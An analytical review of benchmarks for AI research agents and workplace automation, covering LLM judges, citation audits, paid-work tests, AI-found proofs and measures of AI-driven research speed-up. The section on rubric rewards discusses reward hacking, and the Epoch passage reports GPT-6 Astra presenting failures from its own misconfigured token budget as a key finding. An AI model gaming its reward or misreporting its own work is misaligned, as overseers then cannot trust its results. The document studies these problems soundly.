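| Benchmark | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Which of two reports is better | 71.3% of comparisons |
| ResearchRubrics | Whether a report meets a criterion | Macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 |
| LIFESEARCH | Whether a report meets a criterion | 84.3% of verdicts |
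| DRBench Pro | Whether a report covers a relationship | Macro-F1 of 0.89 |

Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving equal weight to each kind of verdict, so a judge can't do well by passing everything. The figures come from different reports and criteria, but the pattern makes sense because deciding whether a report mentions a specific relationship is easier than deciding which of two reports is better overall.

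The judge agreed with the experts on 71.3% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on only 68.4%. Coin tosses would give 50%. On 13 of the 50 tasks, the experts' scores were so inconsistent that Du and colleagues left those tasks out of part of the analysis. The judge can't agree with people much more than they agree among themselves, and some of the disagreement is presumably about taste. This rate of agreement doesn't mean the judge is as good as an expert at finding mistakes, because the experts gave overall impressions of the reports and didn't check every claim.

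Small changes to a rubric can strongly affect the judge. In ResearchRubrics, adding brief examples to the criteria raised agreement by 1 to 3 points, whereas having a language model expand the wording lowered it by about 20. Allowing partial credit also lowered it by nearly 20 points. A judge can also be very consistent but wrong. When Wang and colleagues ran each candidate judge three times on the same reports, one version of Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical verdicts 99% of the time but matched the human labels only 76% of the time. A majority vote over the three runs barely helped any of the judges.

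Rankings of agents can be more reliable than individual verdicts, because random errors average out. Suppose a judge gets 16% of verdicts wrong at random, about the error rate of the best judge for *LIFESEARCH*. An agent that truly meets 70% of the criteria would score about 64%, and one that meets 60% would score about 57%. The gap narrows from 10 points to 7, but over *LIFESEARCH*'s 4,014 criteria the random error in each score is only about half a point, which is too small to reverse the order. This fits a separate ranking study, in which the benchmark's ordering of agents had a correlation of 0.89 with people's ordering.

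Averaging does not remove errors that consistently favour one kind of report. Length is the best-known example. Among the reports that Gemini's and OpenAI's agents wrote for ResearchRubrics, longer ones tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28. At that strength, length would account for only 6% to 8% of the variation in scores, and some of the effect is legitimate, because a longer report has room for more of the required content. Sharma and colleagues point out that separating the two effects would take an experiment that varies a report's length but keeps its information the same. Factors other than length also matter, since Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 produced similar amounts of text in *LIFESEARCH* but their scores differed by 6.9 points.

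Presentation also affects judges. Du and colleagues clean up citation formatting before RACE grading because long or complicated citations distort the judge's scores. Swapping the order of the two reports lowered the judge's agreement with the experts from 71.3% to 69.6%. These effects are small on average, but the leading agents are often only a few points apart.

### Audits of citations

Citations are easier to check than overall quality, and several groups have audited them independently of the agents' developers. The simplest check is whether the cited page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links in reports that agents wrote for DeepResearch Bench. They looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and counted those with no archived copy as invented.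 Some of these links may have led to real pages that the archive missed.

By this measure, Gemini's agent, which had the highest RACE score, invented 13.3% of its links, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues combine the two and report that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with web search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But this difference is due to Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than the ordinary models did on average.

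Invented links are also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in its answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and this appears to be the bigger problem. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations that agents gave when answering open questions in biomedicine. Only 0.7% were fabricated, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the statement they were attached to. A reader who checked only that each paper existed would trust the citations far too much.

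*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and looks for support for every relevant statement, whether or not it has a citation. In August 2025, the researchers put 303 questions to nine public systems. A model judge compared each statement in an answer with each source the system listed. The results allow a comparison with FACT for three of the companies:

| Agent | Citation accuracy in DeepTRACE | Citation accuracy in FACT | Statements no listed source supports |
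|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.1% | 78.0% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | not tested | 74.6% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | not tested | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 81.4% | 53.6% |

The two audits nearly agree on OpenAI, although DeepTRACE tested a newer version, but they differ by more than 30 points on Perplexity and Gemini. Different questions and product updates may explain part of these gaps. The judges may too, since DeepTRACE's judge had a correlation of only 0.62 with human annotators on 100 checks of whether a source supported a statement. Gemini's figure is also uncertain because the paper gives 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in the text.

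Perplexity's 97.5% rate of unsupported statements is hard to reconcile with the rest of its results. Its average answer had about 7 relevant statements, so at that rate most answers would contain no supported statement. Yet the audit also implies about 3.5 accurate citations per answer. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The software also failed to retrieve about 15% of the sources, which could make some supported statements look unsupported. DeepTRACE is good evidence that agents make many claims their sources don't back up, but I would not rely on its exact percentages.

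Automated audits can be badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any digital object. A reader's question prompted a recheck, which did not support the result. The software had extracted the references from PDF files, where missing spaces broke real identifiers and fragments of tables looked like untraceable works.

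Together, the audits suggest that a noticeable minority of an agent's citations fail, and that the failure rate differs widely between products. Most of the agents studied date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train research agents, because a rubric can supply the score that reinforcement learning needs when a task has no single right answer.

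*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup. The model writes several reports for the same request, a judge scores each against a rubric, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The rubric score makes up 50% of the reward, correct format 20%, citation quality 20% and searching enough 10%.

The weights affect what the model learns. Suppose two reports both get full marks for format and searching. Report A scores 0.8 on the rubric and 0.5 on citations, while report B scores 0.7 and 0.9. B's total reward is 0.83 and A's is 0.80, so training favours the better-cited report. If the rubric counted for 65% and citations for only 5%, A would score higher, at 0.845 to B's 0.80, and the model would learn to cover more points with worse citations.

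The quality of the rubric matters even more. Most training pipelines start with a request and have a language model list what a good answer should include, but the list can leave out important points. Zhu and colleagues instead gather documents first, break a topic into questions that can be answered from them, and then write the request and rubric together from that material. A small model trained this way performed as well as an earlier one of the same size, with about a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning.

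Another approach is to learn the criteria from people's choices. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected more than 5,000 requests, each with two reports, and had at least three experts choose the better report in each pair. They then trained a model to write rubrics that would rank the preferred report higher. Using these rubrics as rewards raised agents' scores on DeepResearch Bench. However, the researchers had removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them. This made the comparisons more demanding but gave the model little opportunity to learn how much people mind an obvious mistake.

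Lv and colleagues warn that noisy or incomplete rubrics can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing the task better. If judges favour long reports, for example, training will tend to produce longer ones. If two reports meet the same criteria but one also makes a false claim that no criterion covers, both get the same rubric reward, so the rubric doesn't discourage the false claim.

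Training on rubrics also makes test scores harder to interpret. Both groups evaluated their agents on DeepResearch Bench, where a model judge again applies criteria that a model wrote. An agent trained with one judge may improve on this test partly because its reports are better and partly because it has learned what model judges score highly. Using different models as the training and test judges reduces this problem, but different judges can share preferences. Having people compare reports from before and after training would be a more convincing check.

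### What a high report score shows

A high score on a good rubric is evidence that an agent can work out what a broad request involves, find relevant material and organise it into a readable report. BrowseComp and GAIA test little of this. The agreement between benchmark rankings and human rankings also suggests that the scores reflect qualities readers care about.

A report can cover the right points and still get facts wrong. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored instruction-following and factuality separately for 17 systems on everyday questions, using a judge that looked up claims on the web. Every system scored above 0.91 for following instructions, but factuality scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research got 0.97 for instructions and 0.62 for factuality, so its reports looked complete, but many of their claims failed the check.

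Reports can also be one-sided. DeepTRACE included 168 slanted questions on debated subjects, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. The deep research agents argued only one side in 55% to 95% of their answers. A rubric that took its criteria from the wording of such a question could reward one-sided answers. Checklists can also miss the overall structure of an analysis, so *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its checklists on what expert reports of the same type have in common, using 3,079 Chinese financial reports.

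Like GAIA's short answers, a finished report doesn't show how the agent did the research. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that grading only the final text does not adequately reflect an agent's reasoning and search. An agent that compared six sources might write the same paragraph as one that copied the first source it found, but the agent that copied would be much less reliable on questions where that first source was wrong.

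Errors that nobody anticipated are the hardest to catch. Suppose the rubric for the tram report has 25 criteria on topics such as construction costs, passenger numbers and disruption, and the report meets all of them. But the report also states that the council can borrow £200 million, when the legal limit is £80 million. If none of the criteria covers borrowing, the report scores 100% while recommending a project that the council can't pay for. A citation check would catch the error only if the claim had a citation and the cited page gave a different figure. The council's finance officer would probably notice it at once, which is one reason to have clients or employers judge the finished work.

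## Tests built from paid work

Some evaluators build tests from tasks that employers or clients pay for, and check whether the results are good enough to use. These tests are directly relevant to a common definition of AGI, given in OpenAI's Charter, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A floor plan that a client would accept is an example of such work, while a high BrowseComp score is only indirect evidence that a system can do it.

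### Economic value and human hours

When OpenAI launched its deep research agent in February 2025, it reported an internal test on expert-level tasks. Specialists judged that the agent had automated several hours of difficult manual investigation. The agent's pass rate was more closely correlated with a task's estimated economic value than with the estimated hours a person would need. OpenAI concluded that the tasks that are hard for models are different from those that take people a long time.

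This is plausible, since a task can take a person hours either because there is a lot of it or because it is hard. Copying fees from 200 price lists might take a clerk four hours, and deciding whether a contract exposes a company to a lawsuit might take a lawyer just as long. An agent can read the price lists quickly but may be unable to make the legal judgment. At $20 an hour for the clerk and $150 for the lawyer, the tasks cost $80 and $600, so they differ in price despite taking the same time. OpenAI did not report the number of tasks, the size of the correlations or how it estimated value, so its result is only suggestive.

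### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck.

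For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. A model that matched the professionals would score somewhat above 50%, because a tie counts as a success for both sides.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and 23% as better than the professional's. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, so by this estimate about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use.

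Even so, the time savings were small, because someone has to check which deliverables are usable. A professional needed 404 minutes for the average task. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, at roughly 4.5 minutes, but an expert needed 109 minutes to review its work. If the expert redoes the 61% of tasks that GPT-5 doesn't win, the expected time is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. Fixing work that is almost usable instead of starting again would save more, but the calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

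### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses entire freelance projects as test tasks. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who were paid for the brief, input files and finished product from past work. The 240 projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

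The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to judging each deliverable as a whole. Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of evaluators accept.

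The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers also audited every deliverable marked as a success, which is a better safeguard, at least against wrongly accepted work.

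The best agent at release, Manus, automated six of the projects, or 2.5%. These were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2% of the total value. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables and missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, such as videos that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The few successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are close to what research agents do, along with audio editing and image generation. An agent that could write an acceptable report usually could not produce an acceptable building plan or animation, which is a problem for inferring general ability from research skill.

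Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An improved harness now gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each deliverable until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, because Fable 5 costs more per token. The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects both better models and better test conditions.

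The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with a model judge, which it had calibrated on earlier agents. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, nearly three times the share the human evaluators accepted, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's projects was difficult to judge because its picture of a redesigned bathroom looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to see that the model is malformed.

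On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as the human working time rises, and it may even rise slightly. Agents still fail to transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety does not convert the scores into a time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete reliably. On OpenAI's GDPval, by contrast, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. One possible explanation is that longer tasks are harder within a single kind of work, because more steps can go wrong, but this pattern disappears across work as varied as freelance projects.

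### Agents' Last Exam

Human graders are expensive, so *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) relies mostly on programs that check the finished files. More than 250 industry experts helped build the test, largely from projects that had taken them days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to law, and the researchers keep about 90% of them private.

Most tasks combine a pass-or-fail condition with a quality score. In a machining task, for instance, the checking program might first test whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. If it would, the agent scores zero, however accurate the rest of its program is. Otherwise, the checking program measures how closely the finished surface matches the reference.

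*Agents' Last Exam* reports both the share of tasks with full credit and the average score. These were the results for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, which had the highest overall pass rate:

| Difficulty tier | Tasks | Full credit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Its overall pass rate was 24.0%. The steep drop between tiers is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the tasks. They chose the Near-Term tasks because current agents could partly complete them, and the Last-Exam tasks because most agents failed them.

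The failures suggest that agents lack professional knowledge. In one analysis, about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often improvised a script when the job needed specialised software.

### GDPx

In *GDPx*, the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). It expects AI revenue to be concentrated in a few fields where the most capable models are worth their price. The 206 tasks, made with help from fourteen specialist companies, cover eleven such fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. The firm deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

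Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website at launch in early November 2026 with 12.0%, while GPT-6 Astra had 9.6%. Less than four weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3% for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Safety filters that block some cybersecurity and biology tasks lower several models' scores.

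These percentages don't estimate how much of the work in each field AI can do. SemiAnalysis wanted a test with plenty of room for improvement, and Kan and colleagues describe the expertise needed to write tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time. A low score at launch was therefore part of the design. The rise to 19.3% is more informative because the models improved on tasks that already existed.

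### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work. The project grew out of a smaller test, described in its *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which a researcher gave AI agents some of his own tasks and the agents failed every one. The larger project is particularly relevant to research agents because much of Epoch AI's work is research.

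Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. None of the work met that standard, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of it if an employee had submitted it.

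A single error can matter a lot in research. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and the set leaves out at least one task that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Newer models have not changed the overall result. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

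### Why the scores differ

| Test | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Wins or ties against a professional | 47.6% (October 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks with full credit | 24.0% (June 2026) |
| GDPx | Credit on difficult tasks, all-or-nothing in finance and law | 19.3% (November 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Share of rubric criteria met | 65% (October 2026) |

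Scores on tests built from paid work vary partly because different models were tested, but they also vary for the same model. In 2025, GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons on GDPval and automated 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The standard for success can't explain this gap, because both tests compare a whole deliverable with a professional's.

The choice of tasks explains much more. GDPval tasks took professionals about 7 hours on average and mostly produced office documents, while the freelance projects averaged 28.9 hours and often involved 3D models, video or sound. Other selections would give different results. *JobBench* (2026), for example, has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, chosen partly because workers in them want to delegate some of their duties. A score on any of these tests measures performance on one selection of work, and none of these selections is a random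 sample of work in the economy.

Epoch's 65% looks so much higher than the rest because it includes partial credit. A consultancy might check an agent's market briefings against 20 criteria and send clients only the briefings that meet all of them. If the agent meets each criterion 65% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 65%, but the consultancy could send only about 1 briefing in 5,500 (0.65²⁰).

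| Average share of criteria met | Briefings that meet all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Failures tend to be concentrated in some tasks. If 65% of the briefings were perfect and the rest were blank, the average would still be 65%, but the consultancy could send the perfect ones. Real results fall between these extremes. GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% on the Near-Term tier of *Agents' Last Exam* and got full credit on 38.1% of the tasks, so it averaged about 43% on the others. The top scorers on Epoch's test had nearly the same average, but none of their work was acceptable as submitted.

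Each measure can mislead on its own. Partial credit makes an agent look more useful than it is, because someone still has to find and fix the missing third. Acceptance rates can hide progress. In the consultancy example, an improvement from 65% to 80% of criteria would hardly change the number of usable briefings. The acceptance rate can then jump from 12% to 82% as the agent learns to meet the last tenth of the criteria. An agent with a low acceptance rate therefore probably can't work alone yet, but it may be close to doing so.

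Scores also depend on how much context a request gives. GDPval's requests include all the background needed, and according to *DAYJOB* (2026), expert graders rated 89% of the 220 tasks as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The models Epoch tested had a similar problem with the organisation's visual style. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, where a human designer made a simple one. Missing context probably explains less of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because the researchers checked that each brief contained enough information to finish the project.

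### From tasks to jobs

Sun and colleagues argue that passing their exam shows an agent is ready for sustained work in the profession it covers. But a job also involves deciding which tasks need doing, asking for missing information, and dealing with the consequences of earlier decisions. Test builders often remove these parts because they are hard to standardise. GDPval excludes work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that require talking to the client, so an agent could get a perfect score on both and still be unable to hold a job.

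One newer test, ORGWorld, simulates more of a job. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), 18 models worked through nine-hour days in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow company rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day's result were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a work week about 16% of the time. The failures would matter less if a colleague would notice them and could correct them. The simulation may also be easier than a real job, since Fable 5.2 did not meet Epoch's standard on real work.

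These tests set a high human standard. The Remote Labor Index counts every freelancer's product as a success, although human workers also make mistakes, and it compares the agent with a different specialist on each project. A skilled architect who attempted all 240 projects would probably fail most of the animation and audio work. An automation rate of 15.8% shows that Fable 5 can't replace the freelance workforce, but it doesn't show that the model is less versatile than an individual person. The comparison with specialists is appropriate if AGI means outperforming people at most paid work, but too demanding if it means matching a typical individual.

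Mazeika and colleagues also consider what very high scores would mean. They argue that an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have much the same general cognitive skills as people, so it could learn new jobs as they appeared. Electronic calculators, by contrast, replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs those workers took next. They add that the AI must not have overfitted, meaning that its success must not depend on training too narrowly for existing tasks.

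The argument is reasonable for a system that can do nearly everything, but it is little help in judging one that can do 16%. Such a system might have broad skills that are not yet reliable enough, or it might be good at a few kinds of project and poor at the rest. Results for each category of work would help distinguish these cases, especially if they included new kinds of project that developers could not have trained for.

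## Tests of original research

GAIA, report rubrics and tests of paid work all compare an agent's output with something that already exists, such as an answer key or a freelancer's finished design. Original research aims for a result that nobody has yet, so an evaluator has to establish that the result is both correct and new. Evaluators can easily misjudge whether a result is new, as OpenAI did in October 2025.

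### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed a large number of difficult problems, many still unsolved, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the claims about GPT-5 began with a modest post about problem 339. Bloom's site listed the problem as open, but GPT-5 had found a published solution. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others.

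Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, presented this as a much bigger achievement. He wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder notes that the wording suggested GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself.

Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). On the website, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, commented "this is embarrassing", according to Slashdot. Weil deleted the post.

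GPT-5's search was still useful, because a solution can go unnoticed for decades in a paper that describes the problem in different terms and never mentions Erdős. Finding such a paper takes the kind of persistent search that BrowseComp measures. But Weil's post changed Sellke's "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", which made a good literature search sound like a mathematical breakthrough.

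An evaluator could make the same mistake when building a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark contains 100 problems that a website lists as open, but ten of them have forgotten solutions. A system that only searches the literature could score 10%, the same as a system that proves ten new theorems.

### New proofs in 2026

A year later, AI systems were producing proofs that nobody had found before. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refutes two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. Known methods took roughly n² steps to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero (the 3SUM problem), and roughly n³ steps to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower either exponent.

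The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, and ignoring constant factors, the improvement on 3SUM would save less than 2% of the steps. The result matters for theory because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems can't be solved faster either. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it.

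In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The theorem shows that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, in The Quantum Insider (2026), reports that the company's system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run.

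This proof has been checked in Lean, a language in which people or models can write a proof in enough detail for a small program to check every step. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation, and it is as thorough on the last page of a long proof as on the first. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. If someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes accidentally wrote "two odd numbers", Lean would accept an easy, correct proof of the wrong statement. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

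Lean can't establish that a result is new. A proof copied from a 1960s journal would get the same certificate as an original one, and the solutions that GPT-5 found for the Erdős problems could all have passed Lean's check. Showing that a result is new requires searching earlier work, and no search is certain to cover everything. The evidence of newness is much stronger for a famous problem than for an obscure one. Bloom's site covers many problems, some of which few people have thought about for years, so forgotten solutions are not surprising. A forgotten refutation of the 3SUM assumption is very unlikely, because researchers who relied on the assumption had strong reasons to look for one.

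These results are therefore strong evidence that AI can produce knowledge as well as find it, which counts in favour of AGI if AGI is defined by the ability to make discoveries. But they are demonstrations, which don't establish a success rate. To estimate one, an evaluator would have to choose a list of open problems in advance, search the literature on each, and report every attempt. The AI was also given the problems, as it was given the questions in the search tests.

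### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies have begun to measure how much work their own researchers can hand over to agents. These measurements cover ordinary research tasks that somebody wanted done, and they include the failures.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

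Some of the evidence measures how heavily agents are used. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, their total running time had been less than the staff's working time. Each researcher was also running more experiments. Running time doesn't measure results, because an agent can run just as long without finding anything. OpenAI acknowledges that such data are hard to interpret and that its researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025.

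OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success generally became more common between January and July. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

The analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make its success rates too high. If 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 42 of those succeed, the measured rate is 70%. But if only 16 of the other 40 succeed, the true rate is 58%. Research probably has many tasks with uncertain outcomes, since it can take months to learn whether an analysis was right.

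Fortune (2026) described the data as an unusually detailed picture of automation inside a leading AI company. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The definition also sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help, so a system that finishes a three-day task one time in ten could meet it. The underlying rates are therefore more useful than the announcement that OpenAI had reached its target.

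OpenAI published more of these rates in November, in a follow-up to *Research acceleration* with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
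| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The remaining 54% of the shorter tasks were not all failures, because a person may have helped the agent finish. For tasks that involve writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 25% unaided. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, overlooks the possibility of human help when describing agents as failing the other 75%.

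OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones in both March and October. If routine tasks go from 10% to 65% of the total, the overall success rate rises from 24% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. The actual shift was probably toward harder tasks, since OpenAI's September data showed researchers delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. That would lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' progress.

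Larger budgets may also have helped. At list prices, the median researcher's daily agent use was worth more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. If spending per task rose, some of the gain came from extra test-time compute.

Success varied greatly with the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, compared with 25% for inference and serving code. An average such as 46% is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will complete a particular task.

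### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If agents were doing a large part of AI research, a company's models should improve faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, looked for this effect at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free tokens.

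METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
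| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The figure for all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The range is also wide, from 1.1 to 2.9, and its low end would mean almost no acceleration. The evidence that progress has sped up at all is much stronger than the evidence for a factor of 2.

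Faster progress could have causes other than AI, such as more computing power or more staff. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR is substantially uncertain about this estimate and thinks that other factors probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025.

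Readers can check only part of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have the judgment of well-informed outsiders, which deserves much more weight than a company's own claim, but they can't check that judgment against the redacted evidence.

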